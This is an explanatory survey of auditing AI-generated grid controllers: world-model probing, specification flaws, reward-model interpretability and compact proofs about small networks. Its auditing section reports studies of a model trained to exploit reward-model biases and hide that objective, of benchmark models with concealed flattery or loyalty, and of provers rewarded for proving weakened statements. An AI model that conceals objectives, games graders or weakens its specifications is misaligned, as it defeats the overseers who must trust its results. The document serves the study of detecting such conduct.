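The coherence and force tests are behavioural, meaning they judge a network by its outputs without examining its activations or weights. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach in the orbit study because a large network's internals are hard to understand and may not reflect how it will behave on new data. The force test measures how a network adapts to a new task, which isn't quite the same as what it computes in its current task.

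Behavioural tests can expose contradictions in a world model that high average accuracy hides, though they can't expose a model that is coherent but wrong, such as one in which solar panels never disconnect from the grid. The tests also require engineers to know when two histories lead to the same state, which is easy with a street map and harder with a national grid.

### Finding and editing the simulator's state

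The best-known example of an internal audit involves the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Using probes, they could read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to change a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the information that the probes had found.

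Even so, the network may not have a full model of the game. Vafa and colleagues applied their coherence test to two of these Othello networks. The one trained on artificial games did well and the one trained on championship games did poorly, although the two had scored about equally on simpler tests. In the orbit study, they trained other networks further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves, so these networks seemed to recover only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

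More recently, Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied these methods to two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, probes read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of up to 0.85 and the paddle's position almost perfectly. But a probe on the raw pixels found the paddle just as well, so only the result for the ball shows that the network had extracted something. Zhang also pushed one simulator's activations along the probe's direction, and its predictions changed more as the push got stronger. The test didn't measure whether the ball moved to the right place, and a strong push in almost any direction might change the predictions.

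*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) used stronger controls. Bao trained three simulators on video of a frictionless pendulum, whose energy stays constant, and searched their activations for any quantity that stayed constant during a swing. The search found one in each simulator, with a correlation with energy of 0.967 to 0.975. It found nothing comparable in simulators of a pendulum that loses energy. However, untrained networks also contained quantities that correlated with energy at up to 0.91, so the correlation alone would have been weak evidence of learning.

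When the simulators ran without new video, the energy-like quantity drifted. Holding it steady reduced the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5%, while holding a random quantity steady usually made predictions much worse. The improvement is small, and for one of the three simulators some random corrections worked better. But the audit identified a specific error, which is that the network's predictions violated a conservation law it had learned.

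A simulator can represent the present correctly and still mispredict the effect of an action. Vakalis tested three versions of a video-trained simulator on a running robot. A probe could read the robot's speed from the simulator's activations. He applied the same brief pushes to the robot's joints in the original environment and in the learned simulator, then compared the effects on speed five steps later. All three versions predicted these effects less accurately than assuming the pushes had no effect. Their internal states changed in broadly the right way, but the part that encoded speed moved in the wrong direction and too far. Five simulators of another design avoided this severe failure, though their predicted effects were still inaccurate.

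Locating a state variable doesn't guarantee that engineers can repair it. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a simulator's activations with those it would have computed from the real scene. This improved later predictions in all nine combinations of three simulators and three tasks, but the benefit often faded. In one platform game case, the edit raised accuracy on the terrain from 72% to 96%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70%, compared with 61% without the edit. The researchers also tested ten editing methods that had to estimate the correction without seeing the real scene. In 25 of 90 combinations, an edit that had helped during development made predictions worse on new data.

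The most practical examples so far come from GraphCast, a learned global weather model. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for tropical cyclones, and reports that editing it changed the forecast in a physically consistent way. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a feature associated with rising air reduced the error in central pressure by 2 to 75% in forecasts of seven storms, with a median of 51%. Those figures use the best feature strength for each storm, so forecasters couldn't count on the same gain in advance.

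The same study found features that mattered for accuracy but had no ordinary physical meaning. They seemed to belong to the grid of points on which GraphCast calculates, and an auditor who looked only for physical quantities would miss them. The features may also depend on the particular autoencoder used. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) notes that earlier analyses of GraphCast fitted only one autoencoder to each layer.

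### Replacing the network with a readable model

Engineers can avoid interpreting a network by not using one in the final check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that can include random events. Reviewers can then read its variables and rules to find a wrong sign, an impossible assumption or a missing cause that an expert recognizes, but they can't find a cause that neither they nor the AI thought of. If the verifier still uses the original network, they will also miss any difference between the network and its readable copy.

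In davidad's early draft, engineers keep only the part of a learned world model that people understand. Davidad thinks this is likely feasible for world models but not for policies, since the best play in a game with simple rules can be beyond human understanding. He imagines a record of who has reviewed each part of the model, and AI tools that search for events the model allows but people would find surprising. He cites Google's several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people, as evidence that people can review something so large. But code reviewers mostly check whether a program does what its author intended, while reviewers of a world model must also know whether it describes the world correctly.

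Discarding what people can't understand may reduce accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy for very complex systems, including people. The trade-off is not equally severe for all systems. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) reports a learned model that reproduces the true behaviour of its test systems over long periods with less than a tenth as many parameters as several leading models. But those systems are far simpler than a national grid, and a small network isn't necessarily readable.

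*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a test of whether explicit causal structure is worth having. Researchers would give causal models and ordinary predictive networks the same computing power and evaluate them on interventions unlike any in training. If the predictive networks did as well, the case for causal structure would be overstated.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the trade-off by modeling the uncertain parts as sets of possibilities, as in a sound overapproximation. Suppose rooftop panels supply 2 gigawatts. A large network might use millions of household readings to predict how many panels will disconnect in a dip, but nobody could audit it. A readable model could only bound the loss between 0 and 2 gigawatts, so the verifier would reject a program that keeps only 1 gigawatt in reserve. If engineers can show that at most 60% of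 the panels ever disconnect, the upper bound falls to 1.2 gigawatts. To use a model that people can read, the operator has to keep more spare capacity.

The same method works for probabilities. Suppose a program causes a deep dip on one day in 1,000, and engineers put the chance that a dip leads to a blackout between 5% and 40%. The daily risk of a blackout is then between 0.005% and 0.04%. If the limit is 0.01%, the verifier has to use the worst case and reject the program.

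### A grid simulator with a missing variable

Engineers can give a range only for something they have thought to include. Let *s* stand for everything the simulator keeps track of, such as frequency, line loads, power station output and weather. Let *u* be the share of rooftop panels that are connected, which it doesn't track. If *a* is the program's command, the real grid follows

next state = *F*(*s*, *u*, *a*)

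*u* was 1 in nearly all of the training data, so the simulator learned something close to *F*(*s*, 1, *a*) and is accurate on ordinary days. The verifier then proves that the frequency stays within bounds for every *s* that the program can reach in the simulator. The proof may cover every combination of weather and demand, but no case in which *u* is less than 1.

| Audit | Would engineers find the gap? |
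|---|---|
| Compare predictions with ten years of records | Only if the records include a deep dip and the engineers examine it separately instead of averaging it with the rest |
| Test whether the predictions describe one world | Probably not, because a grid on which panels always stay connected is coherent |
| Look for the variable in the activations | Only if somebody thinks of looking for it. A failed search would be a clue but not proof that it is missing |
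| Read a program that replaces the network | Yes, if a reviewer knows that panels disconnect and notices that the program never mentions it |

Engineers could also apply the idea behind the taxi test to the records. If *s* includes everything that matters, similar events should follow whenever *s* and the command are the same. Suppose the frequency fell to 49.6 hertz on two afternoons with the same loads, weather and commands, then recovered on one and dropped to 48.9 on the other. Either chance plays a larger part than it does in the simulator, or something outside *s* was different. Engineers could then compare the two afternoons, though the discrepancy alone wouldn't identify the panels.

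If the records contain no deep dip, engineers need an experiment on part of the real network, or a precaution that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. One such precaution is to let the simulated supply fall by up to 2 gigawatts at any moment, for no stated reason. The proof would then cover the loss of the panels even if nobody had thought of it, along with any other fault that only reduces supply by up to that amount. It still wouldn't cover other kinds of fault, such as a sensor that reports the wrong frequency.

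### Comparing the generator's predictions with the simulator's

The generator may have its own predictions about the grid, which engineers can ask for or try to read from its activations. They could compare these with the simulator's predictions across thousands of situations and investigate the largest differences first. For example, a language model trained on reports about solar panels might predict a much deeper dip than the simulator does.

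How much auditors learn from comparing the generator's expectations with the simulator's predictions depends on where those expectations came from. Suppose the simulator is wrong in 1% of situations, and the generator agrees with 90% of its correct predictions. A generator that learned from the same data as the simulator might also agree with 90% of its wrong predictions, while one with separate evidence might agree with only 5% of them.

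| Source of the generator's expectations | Chance the simulator is wrong if they agree | Chance the simulator is wrong if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 0.06% | 9% |
| The same data | 1% | 1% |

When the evidence is separate, a disagreement should raise the engineers' estimate of the probability of an error about ninefold, and agreement should lower it. Neither result should change their estimate if the evidence is not separate. Real cases probably fall between these two.

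Studies suggest that agreement among networks trained on the same data is least informative in unfamiliar states, where engineers need it most. Vakalis measured how well disagreement among five simulators trained this way ranked their errors. The correlation was 0.68 when a trained controller chose the robot's actions, but 0.03 when the actions were random and took the robot into less familiar states.

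*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen in a widely used kind of simulator that predicts from its own compressed internal state. When the simulator started in an unusual state, its simulated run tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Five predictors then agreed more and more closely, although the run was moving further from what would really have happened. The simulator could also overestimate rewards when the familiar states were good ones. Similarly, a generator and a grid simulator might both predict that the frequency will recover from a deep dip, because nearly every dip in their shared data was shallow and ended in recovery.

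To make the comparison useful, engineers should take the generator's predictions from a copy that hasn't trained against the simulator, because that training may have taught it the simulator's mistakes. They should also choose a generator that learned about grids from other sources.

Using a model's own signals to direct the search seems to help. Hansen and Wang collected 50 new runs for each unfamiliar task and used them to update the simulator. A controller that planned with the updated simulator scored 0.325 out of 1 when the runs were chosen using one of the warning signals, 0.228 when the actions were random, and 0.362 when the runs came from human players. These signals came from a single simulator, so the result supports comparing two systems only indirectly.

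A disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, and the simulator may turn out to be right. A generator that optimizes for approval of its program could also repeat the simulator's prediction when asked, even if its internal prediction were different. Engineers would then see agreement unless they could read the internal prediction from the generator's activations.

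## Auditing the specification behind the verifier

Even if the simulator had no errors, the operator would still need to audit the specification, because the verifier passes any program that meets it, including one that produces a result nobody wanted.

### How an empty list passes as sorted

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes down one requirement for the output *S*:

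*S*₁ ≤ *S*₂ ≤ … ≤ *S*ₙ

If the program receives [3, 1, 3] and returns it unchanged, the output violates the specification and the verifier rejects it. If the program instead always returns an empty list, the verifier can prove that it meets the specification for every input, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is correct, so a better proof checker would accept it too. The developer never specified that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

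The first repairs that come to mind also leave gaps.

| Specification | A wrong output it accepts for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same set of values | [1, 3] |
| In order, same length and same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | None |

A developer can find these gaps by eye because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. The grid specification has the same kind of gap, since it covers frequency and line loads but not service to customers, but this gap is much harder to spot in a simulated year of operation.

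### Vacuous, weakened and mistranslated statements

A *vacuous* statement is true whatever the program does. The usual cause is a condition that nothing can satisfy, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the specification requires a steady frequency on every day when demand is above 20 gigawatts and below 45 megawatts. Because someone typed "megawatts" instead of "gigawatts", no day meets that condition and every program passes.

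A *weakened* statement has real content, but less than people intended. Suppose the operator wants a single battery setting that is safe in every storm, written ∃*s* ∀*w* safe(*s*, *w*), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Swapping ∃*s* and ∀*w* gives ∀*w* ∃*s* safe(*s*, *w*), which means only that each storm has some safe setting, perhaps a different one each time. That doesn't help an operator who has to choose the setting before the storm arrives.

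Translating a requirement into a formal language can also change its meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a translator uses natural numbers for "supply minus demand is never negative", the formal version holds even during a blackout.

Machine translation can easily produce many such slips. *FVSpec*, a benchmark that the company Galois built with ARIA funding, takes 11,039 tests from real Python projects and uses a team of three AI agents to turn them into Lean specifications. Each test checks a property on many inputs. The agents have to work out which general rule the code is testing, then express it in Lean, where numbers and lists behave differently than in Python.

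Training can make the problem worse if the same AI writes both the statement and the proof. Weak statements are easier to prove, so a reward for finished proofs also rewards weak statements.

### An Erdős problem that was easier than intended

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. Terence Tao then explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but had left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Aristotle had solved the version without that hypothesis, which is easier.

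The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7, and use each power of each base at most once. In the version that Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of every base. A known result called Brown's criterion says that the sums then reach every whole number, provided that no power exceeds the total of the powers before it by more than 1. The powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so for these three bases the total is at least

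(*x* − 1)/2 + (*x* − 1)/3 + (*x* − 1)/6 = *x* − 1

which is just enough. The harder version doesn't allow 1. The smallest power is then 3, so the argument fails at the first step, and Aristotle's proof says nothing about that case.

The Lean statement was a fair translation of what Erdős had written in those two papers, so comparing it with the prose would not have revealed the problem. Only someone who knew the purpose of the question could see the difference. But the ease of the proof was a clue. If engineers get a proof about a grid program much sooner than they expected, they should probably reread the specification before relying on the proof.

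### Checks on a written specification

The easiest check is to look for examples. Engineers can use a solver to try to find one day that meets all the conditions in the specification, which would expose the mistyped unit immediately. They can also search for outputs that the specification accepts and show them to people, which is how a developer would find the empty list.

Another method, which programmers call mutation testing, is to break a good program on purpose and check whether the verifier rejects it. Suppose engineers sabotage 20 copies of a grid program, each in a different way, and the verifier rejects 17. One of the three it accepts cuts off power to a small town, so the engineers know that the specification needs a rule about service to customers. The method covers only the kinds of sabotage that a person or an AI has thought of.

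Two writers can also specify the task separately from the same description, and a prover can then try to show that their versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the prover may find an output that only one version accepts. For sorting, the output [1, 3] can meet only one of the requirements "same set of values" and "same length", depending on the input. But if both writers forgot the same requirement, the prover will confirm that the versions agree despite the omission. Shared omissions are quite likely if both writers are copies of one language model, for the same reason that simulators trained on the same data share their errors.

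Mathematicians often have a good second version of a specification to compare with the first. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, Claude had written about 13 million lines of Lean when it finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. A separate tool confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

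Someone still has to read the statement being proved, even when nobody can read the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in a proof of roughly 17 million lines. Lean could check the steps, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that experts also had to confirm that the code stated the right problem and hid no extra assumptions. That is manageable for a famous conjecture built on definitions that many people have used, but the grid's specification has no such history of use.

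Software developers run into the same limit. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports work on verifying *zkVMs* (systems that prove a computer ran a program correctly, so that others needn't run it again), lists the theorem statements among the things people must trust. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, notes that proofs about them have almost entirely covered soundness (the system never accepts an incorrect run) and rarely completeness (it accepts every correct run). A proof of soundness alone doesn't rule out a system that rejects every run.

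Writing a formal specification can expose mistakes in a design. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how developers of the Monad blockchain began with a prose document about the balance that accounts must hold to cover fees. They wrote a formal model of the document and tried to prove that accounts could always pay. Within a few weeks, they found an error involving a check of only the sender's balance. They started this work before anyone wrote the code, and later proved that the real C++ function matched their model.

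### No-crash proofs for 123 software libraries

Reusing a specification that people already rely on avoids many of these problems. Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, did this in a project described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

Anthropic and Theorem started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. A fuzz test already implies a specification, because its developers want the library to survive any input, but it checks only the inputs it tries. Anthropic and Theorem turned the implied specification into a formal claim that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

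Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs across 123 libraries and that the work took a few weeks. Because the claims are about machine code, people don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust the model of the computer, which describes a RISC-V processor running one thread under a simplified Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

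The proofs revealed errors that years of random testing had missed. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, lists several. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

"Doesn't crash" is harder to misunderstand than most specifications, but it is also weak, since a sorting library that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Developers can strengthen it with assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that must hold at that point. A test that sorts a list and asserts that every value is still there would make the proof cover the full sorting specification.

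Claude also patched some of the bugs before proving that the repaired code was safe. A patch that disabled a feature would make it easier to prove that the code doesn't crash, and nobody could detect the missing feature from the proof. Somebody therefore has to check separately that the patched libraries still work as intended. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and previously unpublished components that people have to trust. It has invited others to check them.

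Theorem had earlier generated specifications directly from existing code. Its *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating Rocq code into Lean. For any piece of source code, the tool writes a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, then grades an AI's translation and proof against it. This approach suits rewrites and translations, where the old behaviour is the right answer, but it also carries over every mistake in the original.

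### How much a stated rule helps

Proofs that software won't crash generally miss *logic bugs*, where the software runs smoothly but breaks a rule its developers had in mind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared ways of using language models to find such bugs. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four software projects containing 21 known logic bugs. In half the trials the model had to infer the rule from the code, and in the other half the researchers supplied it.

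Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that when the model wrote informal arguments for the code's correctness, it found eight of the 21 bugs without the rule and all of them with it. When it reviewed the code as an agent, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. For this model, then, much of the difficulty was in working out what the code was supposed to do.

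Newer models are better at guessing the rule. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code without the rule. Memory may explain some of this result, because recent models could recall at least eight of the 10 bugs that developers had disclosed by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

Anthropic has also built an agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have and then searches for inputs that violate them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages. A grid operator could use such an agent to draft missing rules, but the agent may miss requirements that the code's author left out. If a program contains nothing about small towns, an AI reading it has little reason to infer that the program should keep them connected to the grid.

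### Reading a reward model

Some specifications are neural networks. A *reward model* is a network that scores an AI's answers, and developers use it when they can't write down what a good answer is. They show people pairs of answers and train the network so that the score *r* predicts which one people prefer:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The generator then trains against these scores. Auditors have to examine a reward model's behaviour or internals because they can't read it clause by clause.

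Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted standard interpretability tools to reward models. Most such tools end by asking which word the network is about to produce, but a reward model produces only a number:

*r* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the final list of activations, and *w* and *b* are fixed after training. In this kind of network every layer adds to *h*, so the score is an exact sum of contributions from the layers. Researchers can apply *w* to the activations at each layer to see where a preference for one answer appears. They can also measure how closely the direction for a concept, such as agreement with the user, aligns with *w*.

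Nadaf tried the tools on two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each, using about 695 pairs of answers. In Skywork, the difference between the better and worse answer reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, preferences formed earlier and much less consistently.

Each of these networks has 64 parts, two per layer. The main result, which is a warning about the method, is that the size of a part's contribution to the score didn't predict how much the score depended on it. Nadaf measured dependence by replacing a part's activations with those from the other answer in the pair. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its activations barely changed the score. Replacing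 those of a part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate for a late part, while everything downstream depends on the early parts. That's plausible, but 30 points is nearly five times the average gap between better and worse answers on that kind of question, so the replacement may have pushed the network into a state it never normally reaches. The comparison also used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model.

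The concept measurements look more useful to an auditor. Adding the direction for a concept to Skywork's activations raised its score by a steady amount.

| Concept | Alignment with *w* in Skywork | Change in score per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.00 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.83 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.71 |

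Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both raise the score, so the six directions probably share something other than the traits they are named for, perhaps a general difference between the two kinds of example text. The results may therefore not show that a generator trained on Skywork will learn to flatter people at length. The last column is also about 2.9 times the middle one in every row, so the experiment may mostly restate the alignment instead of confirming it independently.

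Skywork's behaviour suggested the opposite. When Nadaf gave it matched answers with and without sycophancy, it strongly penalized the sycophantic ones. That test used two pairs of answers, and Nadaf describes the built-in tests as diagnostic rather than statistical. The two models had opposite biases on confident wording and formatting, again with two pairs each.

For now, the library can suggest biases to test, but it can't certify that a reward model has none. Nadaf proposes two experiments that would be much more informative. In one, researchers would deliberately leave a quality such as accuracy out of a reward model's evaluation and see whether the library predicts that a generator will sacrifice it. In the other, they would remove an unwanted concept from *w* and check whether a generator trained on the edited model still learns the unwanted behavior.

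The tools need the reward model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on the private ones that leading AI companies train with.

### Reading the generator to find flaws in its specification

A generator trained against a flawed specification may encode more information about the flaws than the people who wrote the specification have. Auditors can therefore examine the generator's internals to find errors in the specification.

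Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether people can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited some that were left out of this training. That suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, in addition to a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

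Four teams then looked for any worrying behaviour in the model and its cause, without being told how the model had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover it.

The successful teams found several ways in:

- *Sparse autoencoders.* Auditors looked at which features were active while the model answered, then at the training texts that activated those features most strongly. Some of the texts were about the biases of reward models.
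- *Searching the training data.* Once auditors suspected something about reward models, a search turned up the invented documents, which listed the biases outright.
- *Changing the speaker.* The model had learned to keep its secret as the assistant. When auditors got it to write the user's side of a conversation instead, it could reveal what it knew.

Only the first of these is interpretability in the sense of reading activations. The game also can't show how much the weights helped, because the three teams that had them also had the training data. An outside auditor of a commercial model would usually have neither the weights nor the training data.

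A second Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at a model trained in this way and found that features connected with reward-model biases were active on the tokens that mark conversation turns, whatever the topic. An operator might hope to find similar features in a generator that routinely reasons about its grader.

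But the auditors had an important advantage in the game because the model had been given explicit descriptions of the biases, so it had information to reveal. A generator that runs the grid's frequency low purely out of habit might have no such information, and auditors could then find the habit without finding an objective behind it.

A generator's representation of its grader can also be wrong. In METR's investigation, some agents worked to get past a check that nobody had built. Auditors should therefore treat each bias they extract as a hypothesis and test it on the grader. To test for a bias towards chocolate, they would take 100 recipes, add chocolate to a copy of each, and compare the scores. If the copies score higher, the specification has a flaw that the developers can correct. Similarly, power grid engineers who had trained a reward model on their own ratings might learn from the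 generator that the reward model gives higher scores to smooth frequency charts. They could check this by showing the reward model the same simulated day with two charts, one smoother than the other.

### Automating the audit

Auditing each new model would take a team of researchers too long if every audit required three days, so Anthropic has tried giving these audits to AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent investigated the same kind of model with chat and interpretability tools. Single investigations identified the hidden objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

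*AuditBench* (2026) extends this to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. The behaviours include flattering users and secret loyalty to a country. Researchers can use the benchmark to give an investigating agent different tools and compare how often it succeeds with each.

Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other language models to generate a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools worked well in isolation but didn't improve the agent's results, because the agent had to decide when to use them and interpret their output. Behaviours implanted with some training methods were also much harder to find.

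These results weaken the case for relying mainly on interpretability to find a specification's flaws. A sensible operator would start with varied prompts and a search of the training data, then use activations to investigate what those methods found or to look where they found nothing. The benchmark also counts only behaviours that researchers planted, and it is much harder to measure how many unplanned ones an agent would find.

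### Whose intentions the specification should express

Each of these audits compares a specification with what somebody meant, so it has no single answer when the people involved want different things. Even for sorting, one user may want duplicates removed while another needs every entry kept.

Suppose the operator asks 100 people to compare two ways of running the grid. Plan A is cheaper but cuts power to a few remote villages on winter evenings, and plan B keeps everyone connected. Sixty people prefer A and 40 prefer B. A reward model that fits these votes scores A higher than B by log(60/40), about 0.41. A generator that maximizes the score will choose A every time, not 60% of the time, so the views of the 40 have no effect on the result.

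Interpretability could help people notice this. It might reveal that *w* is closely aligned with the direction for low cost but hardly aligned with the direction for remote customers. In a model like ArmoRM, it could show how much weight each of the 19 objectives gets for a particular request. But suppose the 40 who voted for B all live in the villages. The activations of the reward model and the generator can't determine whether those votes should count for more, or whether any majority should be able to choose A. A regulator or a legislature can decide that, and until one does, engineers have no standard for calling the reward model's preference for A an error.

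## Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Researchers have used interpretability to look for faults, and have also used an explanation of how a network works as part of a proof about its behaviour. This is the closest combination of interpretability and verification so far, but it has worked only on very small networks.

A gatekeeper usually proves something about one output, such as that a particular program keeps the grid's frequency within bounds in the simulation. A proof about the generator *G* itself would cover every input *x* in a stated range *D*:

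for every *x* in *D*, *G*(*x*) meets the specification

An operator who had such a proof could install programs without checking each one. The proof would be most useful for a network that controls the batteries directly and sends a new command every second, because a verifier may not have time to check every command. A weaker kind of proof bounds an average, for example by showing that the output is acceptable for at least 95% of the inputs in *D*. That doesn't help much with today's program, because today's input might be among the other 5%. Both kinds of proof cover only inputs in *D*, and both depend on the specification and, for effects on the grid, on a world model.

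### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer with one attention head, a part that sets how much the network draws on each number in the list. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

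There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by more than 64.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out what the networks do. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the list 5, 20, 19, 3, the head puts about 77% of its weight on 20 and nearly all the rest on 19, so 20 gets the highest score.

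This makes most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. The head's output is a weighted average of what each number contributes, so if the network is right on a set of simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. A number's position in the list hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of trying every order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is why the proof is called "cubic". Even shorter proofs group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the group.

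| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof without one algebraic step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The step missing from the last row deals with two quantities that both depend on the same number in the list. The weaker proof takes the worst case of each separately, as if that number could have two values at once. One of the quantities depends almost entirely on that number, so the better proof combines most of it with the other quantity before taking the worst case.

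Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter kind. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks, with lists of various lengths. Shorter proofs generally used more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computing than brute force, but it allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, whereas a typical network gives about 13,000.

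A mistaken interpretation can't make these proofs false. Each strategy calculates a number from a network's weights, and a theorem guarantees that, for any network with the same architecture, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood a network, they get a low number, perhaps close to zero. A faulty probe, by contrast, can fail to flag a bad program and give the operator false confidence.

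Because a poor explanation gives a loose bound, researchers can also use such proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared explanations of networks trained on operations from abstract algebra, and the more complete explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations of a network's mechanism, whatever technique produced them.

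The networks that pick the largest number lack the layers of simple neurons that make up much of a normal language model. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to one such layer, with 512 neurons, in a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. They could then bound the approximation error from the weights, without running the network on every pair of numbers.

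### Why small errors ruin the bound

Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 3 points, and a network has 100 parts that nobody understands, each of which can raise or lower the lead by 0.1. If the parts are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel and typically total about 1 point, so the network nearly always gives the right answer. But a proof has to cover the case where all 100 parts lower the lead at once, by a total of 10 points. Unless someone can show that this never happens, they can't prove that the network gives the right answer, even if it does.

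The same problem appeared in the real networks. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices, and Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the product with a much simpler matrix. But when they simplified the matrices separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy guarantee was worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but the shorter proof was supposed to save that work.

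Errors can combine in more ways in networks with more layers, which is a serious obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could follow for why a network's errors don't build up.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the project, but considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. In ARC's essay *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton argues that the difficulty is having to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, although everyone expects about a tenth of them to be zeros.

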